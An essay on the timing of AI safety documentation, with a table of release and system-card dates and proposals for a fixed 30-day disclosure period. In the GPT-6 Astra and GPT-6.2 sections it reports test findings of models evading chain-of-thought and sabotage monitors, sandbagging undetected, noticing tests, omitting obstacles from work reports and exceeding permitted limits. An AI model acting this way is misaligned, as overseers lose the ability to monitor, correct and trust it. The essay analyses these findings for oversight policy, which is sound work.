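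The table counts from the first day any outside customer could use the model for its own purposes. That includes experimental versions and previews, even if only a few selected organisations had access. Access only for testing doesn't count, and California's law makes roughly the same distinction. The document's date is the date of its first public version. The table deliberately includes the best-known disputes, so it can't show how often documents are late in general.

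| Release | Who got it first | First access | Document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Subscribers to the most expensive plan | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Developers and paying subscribers | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Meta Llama 4 | Anyone, by download | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Developers | 14 April 2025 | None | No document |
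| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Paying customers and developers | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | Paying subscribers and developers | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | The public and developers | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | Paying subscribers | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
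| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI's customers | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026, as an appendix to the Astra card | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying subscribers and developers | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

Whether the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was late depends on which date counts as the release. Google opened an experimental version in March 2025 and declared the model generally available on 17 June. The card came out 22 days after the first date and 62 days before the second. The earlier date is the better one for safety purposes, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can do so even if its developer calls it experimental.

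Similarly, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, before publishing its system card. It published the card more than three weeks after the first subscribers got access, on the day it extended access to cheaper plans.

### Late and missing documents

Google said it had not published a card with the March version of Gemini because that version was experimental. It said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card in April, before general availability, and a fuller one later that month. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises of openness it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its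 public commitments.

The commitments did not define when a release begins, so both sides could cite them. Google's reading allows a developer to keep a widely used model in "experimental" status for months.

The argument over GPT-4.1 was about which models need a safety report. OpenAI launched the model on a Monday and had published no report by Tuesday morning, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A spokesperson said there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch pointed out that safety reports were fairly standard across the industry, and that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

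OpenAI's answer has some merit, since a developer that had to write a full card for every small or cheap model would probably write worse ones. But nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim about GPT-4.1, because the test results that would show whether the model was dangerous normally appear in a card. The same problem arises when development banks put a project in a lower risk category and then publish little about it.

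xAI had the longest delay in the table. After it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That may well have been true, but outsiders could not see any results until late August, six weeks after customers began using the model.

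### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra is the most useful case because OpenAI said a lot about the model before selling access to it. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest being Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

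OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement was quick, but it contained no test results.

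A second post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed on 18 August. It described a two-week pause in some training and a new monitoring system for Astra and other powerful models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An outside security engineer could have given useful feedback on this procedure, but OpenAI still hadn't said how capable Astra was.

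The evidence came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI now believed that Astra was Critical, and gave some of its reasons:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
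- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.

Two days later OpenAI began giving "a limited set of organizations" access to the model, as quoted on Willison's weblog. It published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Notebookcheck reported that by 4 September the rollout had reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, one of the cheaper paid plans. Those subscribers could read the full card about a day before they could use the model.

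### What readers learned too late

The card contained at least one important piece of bad news that was missing from the 1 September post. Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI uses software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI presented this monitoring as one of its protections in the post, but reported in the card that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

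OpenAI reasonably noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But someone who read only the 1 September post would have had no reason to ask how well the monitoring worked on Astra in particular. The news site Transformer was able to write only after launch that the card gave "a worrying picture" of a model that researchers couldn't understand or confidently control.

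OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning. The decision was open for most of that time, but the public had little evidence to comment on. By the time OpenAI published test results, it had already concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Neither post asked for comments or explained how OpenAI would deal with any. The government agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI had promised to involve were better placed to influence the decision, since they could test the model itself.

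An outsider who spotted a serious flaw on 1 September would have had two days to report it, with no access to the model and no right to an answer. They might still have got OpenAI's attention, because OpenAI had already delayed the model once and a credible warning about a model of this kind would have been hard to ignore.

The card also changed after publication. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, and added that seeing no failures in them doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also rewrote the section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected scores on a health test because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly.

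None of these corrections looks serious enough to have stopped the release, but they show that OpenAI found mistakes and unclear passages in its own document within 19 days. OpenAI doesn't say whether outside readers prompted any of the changes, and some might have come from staff who had time to reread the text. If OpenAI had published the card three weeks before the launch, customers would at least have started with the corrected version.

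### GPT-6.2 and disagreements among testers

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026. The two GPT-6.2 models became available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers the same day, according to Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

According to this card, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to help build better AI. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

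*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, points out conflicting test results on biological risk. OpenAI's own tests showed little change since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside group, found both gains and losses. Zvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back. That is a guess, and the groups may have measured different things. Either way, although the model was already on sale, a biologist reading the card on 17 November had good reason to ask for an explanation.

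Zvi also says that on launch day OpenAI edited the card's wording on self-improvement to sound less like a prediction and more like a possibility. He thinks the change made little difference, but a reader who wanted to compare the two versions would have had to save the first within hours.

### Limited releases and a release that never came

Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. The table dates the card to day zero because those organisations were using the model for real work. The card also gave everyone else a kind of advance notice, since the public could read about the model without being able to use it, and critics could argue about whether anyone should release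 a model like it more widely.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber in stages. The model is designed for security work such as finding flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. On 5 November 2026, only a few customers that OpenAI had vetted could use it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work. OpenAI said the model had helped write working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. An expert who thought the vetting was too weak had a few weeks to object before the second group of customers got access, but could not object before the first group did.

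OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was permitted to do in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 28 September, and Reuters (2026) summarised the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

It is encouraging that OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of its own tests. But developers write system cards for releases, so a model that fails its tests may never get one, even though details of the failure could help other developers more than another card for a model that passed. OpenAI's list of releases shows that a smaller model from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out on 29 September, the day after the Journal's report. Customers would have had good reason to ask whether it shared the larger model's fault. GPT-6.2 Astra followed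 seven weeks later, and a public account of what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 would have helped readers judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### What companies promise about timing

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine of the twelve covered when or how often the company would test its models, typically during training and both before and after deployment. A commitment to test before release does not specify when the public will see the results.

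The promises about publication are looser. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments" but didn't define the phrase or give a date. That wording is consistent with the company's position on GPT-4.1. Anthropic's policy at the time tied the publication of summaries to deployment, and the company followed it by publishing the Claude Opus 4 card on the day of the model's release. Neither company promised the public time to read the documents before a release.

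Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Their more telling complaint is that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

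When a company names a publication date, anyone can check whether the company met it. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May, and the final framework is dated 20 August, the same as the Grok 4 card. OpenAI promised on 1 September to share the details of its Astra testing in the system card "at launch", and it did.

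On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. They will do this during training and internal use, well before a system card would normally appear.

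Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators.

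OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the day after it announced the agreements, so none of the four could have reported on the model before its release. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI released or extended at least four sets of GPT-6 models between early September and mid-November 2026, so it may well release several more before Apollo finishes.

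## How a fixed disclosure period for AI releases could be designed

No published proposal appears to require a frontier developer to make its safety document public a fixed number of days before release. The closest proposals set a period for a different audience or start it on a different day. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing a model in confidence for up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners get it. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring developers to release a small, publicly downloadable "analog" of each frontier model for study within one to three months after deploying the full one. The designs below therefore apply rules from other fields to AI, and nobody has tried them.

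### Which events start the clock

Public release is the easiest trigger to observe. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, defines deployment much as California does and also excludes access that is mainly for evaluation. Outside evaluators could therefore test a model during a disclosure period without ending the period. The bill requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so Congress could create a disclosure period by changing those words to "at least 30 days before".

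A rule for updates is harder to write. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have required a new system card when a developer adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing model. The FRONTIER Act covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), if the change calls for a new risk assessment. If further training made a model better at biology but the developer still offered it through the same website, the change wouldn't clearly fit that definition, although the result might count as a new model. The bill would have a Commerce Department official write detailed criteria within 180 days, which is better than leaving each developer to set its own test, as California does.

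The disclosure period could also start before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies first tell the government about planned training runs, and later perhaps submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, with feedback from outside assessors. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also want developers to document a model's intended capabilities and risks before training. They draw on medical AI, where they think disclosure at deployment is not enough because many failures begin with choices made during development.

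Comments could change more before training than after it, because more choices are still open. But the document could contain only predictions, and Belfield himself points out that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. A public testing plan would suit this stage better than a long waiting period. Outsiders could object to a missing test months before the results were due, and the release document could then be shorter.

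A rule also has to define which developers it covers. The FRONTIER Act applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Using the same threshold for a disclosure period would spare small companies the delay, but it would not cover a smaller developer that released an equally dangerous model for anyone to download.

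### A draft or a report on a finished model

A developer could publish a draft while still training the model, or finish the model first and report on that exact version. Publishing a draft delays the release less, but people may spend 30 days reading about a version that no longer exists. With a finished model, readers know which version they are judging. But if someone finds a fault on day 20 and any repair restarts the disclosure period, the developer would have a strong reason to release the model without fixing it.

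A sensible compromise is to fix the version at the start and let the clock keep running through changes that only reduce risk:

| Late change | Effect on a 30-day period |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording, or a corrected score that stays on the same side of a risk threshold | Continues; the developer marks the change |
| Stricter filter, or fewer customers with access | Continues; the developer repeats its main safety tests and publishes the results |
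| Corrected score that crosses a risk threshold | Restarts |
| More training to improve the model's abilities | Restarts |
| New tool, such as the ability to run code on other computers | Restarts |
| Download in place of online access | Restarts |

The second row requires the repeated tests because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can change its behaviour elsewhere. A rule that restarts the clock if any dangerous-capability score moves by more than three points would need much larger tests, or the same questions both times. If a model scores 62% on 200 questions and the developer tests it again on 200 new ones, the score will move by more than three points about half the time, even if the model has not changed.

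### How many days

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single capabilities index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models stayed at the top of the index for a median of roughly 49 days. The table compares five disclosure periods with that figure. The third column assumes that one developer has to wait and its rivals don't.

| Period | Share of the median lead | Time left at the top | What reviewers could do |
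|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4% | 47 days | Read the document and spot obvious gaps |
| 14 days | 29% | 35 days | Check the statistics and compare thresholds; run a few tests |
| 30 days | 61% | 19 days | Attack the safeguards for about three weeks, with a hurried reply from the developer |
| 60 days | 122% | None; a rival overtook it 11 days before release | The same, with time for repairs and a second round of tests |
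| 120 days | 245% | None; a rival overtook it 71 days before release | Longer studies with human volunteers |

Half of the models led for less than 49 days, so many would do worse than the third column suggests. But if every developer had to wait, the order of releases would stay the same and each model would lead for as long as it does now, only later. A universal rule would also make early notice less useful to rivals, since a competitor couldn't rush out its model first unless its own document was already public.

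The White House and AI companies have already bargained over periods of similar length, though for confidential government access. A draft of the executive order asked for 90 days, and ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported, citing CNN, that some companies wanted 14. The period in the final order is up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These figures suggest that companies regard two weeks as tolerable, but they are little evidence of how long reviewers need.

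A disclosure period may delay a release by less than its full length, because a developer can negotiate with customers, test its servers and train staff while the public reads the documents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a 30-day period that began with the warning would have delayed the release by only three days. But a period that began when OpenAI published its test results, on 1 September, would have delayed the release by four weeks, to 1 October.

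### A 30-day calendar

There is little good evidence on how long outside testing takes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and found several new weaknesses. He was testing the systems around the models, not a model awaiting release, so three weeks is only a rough guide.

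With that figure, and with publication on 1 June, the period might run like this:

| Dates | Reader with only the document | Evaluator with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 June | Compares the risk thresholds with the developer's earlier ones and lists missing tests | Sets up access and agrees on what must stay confidential |
| 4–24 June | Checks margins of error, questions the methods and sends comments | Repeats a sample of the tests and tries to get past the safeguards |
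| 25–30 June | Waits for the developer's answers | Shows the developer what went wrong and retries a few attacks after repairs |
| 1 July | Reads the final document and the answers | Publishes its conclusions |

A reader who has only the document can still question the developer's reasoning. For example, anyone could have read that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and asked why OpenAI was still relying on monitoring. But that reader has to trust that the scores are correct and that the testers tried hard.

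Some faults appear only when people use the model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, describes how another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and told US officials. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide, and it later lifted the restrictions. Nobody could have found that weakness by reading a system card, so a disclosure period needs at least a few evaluators with access to the model.

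Even evaluators can't check everything in a month. A study of whether a model helps volunteers with laboratory work would probably take longer. Rare failures are also hard to find. If an evaluator makes 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million attempts a day would produce 3,000 successes.

The analog models that *Position* proposes might help people who have no access, if developers released them at the start of the disclosure period instead of after deployment. Researchers could use them to study how the training method shapes a model's behaviour. But a small model may lack the dangerous abilities of the large one, so a reassuring result wouldn't show that the large model is safe.

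Six days is very little time for the developer to answer. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 14 days to respond to an assessor's recommendations, and the assessor seven days to judge the response. Adding three days of setup and three weeks of testing brings the total to 45 days, nearly all of the median lead. A 30-day period with the same time for setup and replies would leave only six days for testing. I would treat 30 days as close to the minimum for a review that includes attacking the safeguards, and 14 days as enough for a review of the document alone.

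Reviewers would also have to handle several releases at once. If OpenAI had kept its release dates and published 30 days ahead, it alone would have had three disclosure periods open at once from 30 August to 3 September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sexton thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is already too small for systematic assessments, and wants at least $100 million a year.

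### What happens if a developer doesn't wait

A daily fine is simple but may be too small. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If Congress applied that clause to a 30-day disclosure period, a developer that skipped the whole period might owe $30 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 13 hours. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

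A court order blocking an early release is better than a fine, provided it comes in time. The FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General ask for an injunction, and a judge could check the publication and release dates quite quickly. The safety document should state the earliest release date, because officials can't stop a release they don't know about. A large fine matters most for downloadable models, because a court order can't recall them once they are released.

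Neither of these makes anyone read the comments, so the rule could also require developers to publish an answer to each substantive point before release. US environmental agencies had this duty for decades, and it is better than no response, but developers would have to handle a large number of comments. Form letters are easy to group, but a language model can write thousands of comments that all look different. The rule could reasonably require developers to answer the evaluators point by point and everyone else by subject.

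The rule could also let an outside body record an objection without giving it a veto. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private assessors would sign an opinion on whether a developer's planned repairs are adequate, and the developer would send that opinion to the Commerce Department. A disclosure rule could require such an opinion before each release and make it public. The developer could still go ahead after a negative opinion, much as a development bank can approve a loan without the American vote, but customers, insurers and courts would know that it had acted against expert advice. Sexton warns that the companies would pay their own assessors, who might approve plans without proper scrutiny.

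The bill has a stronger remedy for emergencies. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Sexton complains that nobody has to decide before release whether to block a model. A disclosure period wouldn't force that decision either, but it would make the emergency power easier to use before release, because the 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than the 30-day period.

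### Rushed work and risks before release

There is a serious argument against tying safety requirements to releases at all. Developers are usually rushing to launch, and launches are already complicated. If a launch requires a safety document, managers will make sure it is finished on time, even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers will drop more useful work to finish it.

A disclosure period tied to release may also start too late. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and during that time thieves could steal it, or it could sabotage research or escape control. A rule about releases may lead people to think that nothing dangerous happens earlier. It also doesn't cover models that are never released, which matters most if a company's internal models are far ahead of the ones it sells. Strict release requirements could even lead a company to keep its best model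 internal.

Advocates of this argument prefer reports every quarter, or within about a month after each release. They accept that a dangerous model might then be released before anyone has reported on it, leaving the public to rely on evidence about an earlier model. That is tolerable if progress is slow and steady and the existing safeguards would stay adequate for some months, but not if AI begins to speed up its own development.

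The complaint that safety reports are rushed is persuasive against same-day publication, where the report and the product have the same deadline. A disclosure period makes the report due earlier and leaves 30 days to correct mistakes before the release. It also makes a late report a bigger problem for the developer, because each extra day spent on the first version delays the release by a day. I suspect the first version would be at least as rushed as today's system cards, but that the final version would be better. The value of that trade depends on whether competent people read the first version.

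Periodic reports only partly avoid the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose a report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They admit that such changes may be frequent and could tempt developers to rush. A fixed 90-day schedule is easier to enforce, but the latest report would be 45 days old on average when a new model came out. By Epoch's figure, the lead would change nearly twice between reports.

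A company could publish a quarterly report and also a short document 30 days before each release. The quarterly report would cover the company's security, monitoring and internal models, and the shorter document would cover the new model's test results and what had changed since the last report. The company would then have less to write in the weeks before a launch.

### Internal deployment

A fixed period could also apply before a company uses a model internally, but it would need a date to count from. Charnock and colleagues note that internal systems change continuously, through further training and new connections to other software, so deployment may have no clear start. They therefore focus on regular reports about the models a company uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining its own infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models.

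Their reports would cover capabilities, use, safeguards and internal rules. Four questions come first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the company's main training systems does a human expert review, and how?

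The last question is particularly useful because its answer is a number that people can track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 40% in six months, outsiders would know that AI was shaping its successors with much less supervision, even if the company had not announced a new model.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would address most worries about trade secrets, though a regulator might still dislike what it reads. Verification is a bigger problem, since outsiders can't confirm a report without seeing the models and the systems around them. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could count against them later. That seems optimistic for a company that expects to be far ahead of everyone else by the time anyone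 checks. They also cite a better safeguard, a 2026 assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

A public 30-day wait before internal use would be a drastic change. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether Claude Mythos Preview behaved as intended before making it widely available to staff. Rivals would also learn about a model months before its release. A more modest option would build on Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. If the company gave a regulator a safety report on the first day and published a summary after the wait, the regulator would have two weeks to object, with no added delay. The public would still see the summary too late to comment, so this would be confidential notice rather than advance disclosure.

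### Urgent security fixes

A disclosure period without exceptions could cause harm by delaying urgent fixes. If a developer discovers that a simple phrase lets customers bypass a model's safeguards, it should repair the model the same day. A rule that required it to publish the problem and then wait 30 days before releasing the fix would reveal the weakness to attackers and give them time to exploit it.

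The exemption should cover only changes that do nothing except close a weakness. The developer could release the repair immediately, tell the regulator within 72 hours, and publish an account within 14 days, or later if other products had the same weakness. A developer could abuse the exemption by bundling an upgrade with the repair and calling both urgent. If an update also raised the model's abilities, the developer would therefore have to release the repair separately and hold the upgrade until the disclosure period ended. Separating them may be hard when both come from the same round of training, in which case the developer could use a filter or switch off the affected feature until the period ended.

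A disclosure rule could let vetted defenders start using a model to repair software on day one and make general customers wait until day 30. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Making the defenders of those systems wait 30 days for such a model would be foolish if attackers might soon have a similar one. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first. The FRONTIER Act would allow something close to this by letting a developer defer its public report when it deploys a model under confidentiality for security reasons, as long as officials have the report by then.

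### The cost of delay, at home and abroad

Delay has an ordinary economic cost for other customers. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) points out that a review step could affect businesses that plan their products around new models. While customers wait, they lose the difference in value between the new model and the one they already have. If the new model were worth $5 million a day more to its users than the old one, a 30-day wait would cost them $150 million. For preventing a $10 billion disaster to justify that cost, the wait would have to reduce the chance of the disaster by at least 1.5 percentage points. A 120-day wait would have to reduce it by at least six percentage points.

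These numbers are invented, and they ignore smaller benefits such as better safeguards and more honest system cards. They still suggest that a long wait for every frontier model would be hard to defend, because most models probably don't carry a 1.5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. A long wait is much easier to defend for a model whose developer can't rule out its own highest risk level. A rule might require 14 days in general and 30 to 45 for those models. Developers would then have a reason to rate their models lower, as bank staff sometimes did with dams.

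One advantage of a fixed period for companies is that, unlike discretionary review, it has a set end. Sexton worries that a government reviewer could take far too long, and that politics already affects decisions about releases. The executive order leaves officials considerable influence, since they may help choose a developer's early partners. According to Tom's Hardware, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could let the administration punish companies that fall out with it. Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* reports that the commentators Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo both thought the order's scheme was probably worse than nothing. They were criticizing confidential government access, but their criticism is a warning that an early-review rule isn't automatically better than no rule.

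Unequal rules would cause different problems within a country and between countries. If California required a 30-day wait and Texas required none, a developer would probably wait everywhere, because it could hardly keep an online model out of one large state. Ball argues that frontier AI is plainly interstate commerce and needs a federal law that overrides state laws. A single federal period would at least stop states from setting different ones.

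Some fear that a disclosure period would let a rival country get ahead. Amodei has said that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, and 30 days is about 8% of a year, while 120 days is about a third. But if every American model came out 30 days later and companies kept training the next one in the meantime, the lead would shrink by 30 days in total, not 30 days per model. It would shrink further if developers needed revenue or customer feedback to make progress. Companies could keep using their models internally, so the wait would slow their sales more than their research.

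A country could apply its disclosure period to every model sold there, including foreign ones. Developers might then launch elsewhere first, leaving its own citizens to benefit last. The approach also fails for downloadable models, because releasing one in any country in practice makes it available everywhere.

Governments could make compliance easier by accepting the same document and counting the disclosure period from its first publication in any country. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills and foreign rules already tend to have similar requirements, including a safety framework, some public disclosure of it and a risk assessment. Under this arrangement, a developer that published in English on 1 June could release in every participating country on 1 July. Countries that needed a translation would have to request it on the first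 day, or their readers would have less time with the document than everyone else.
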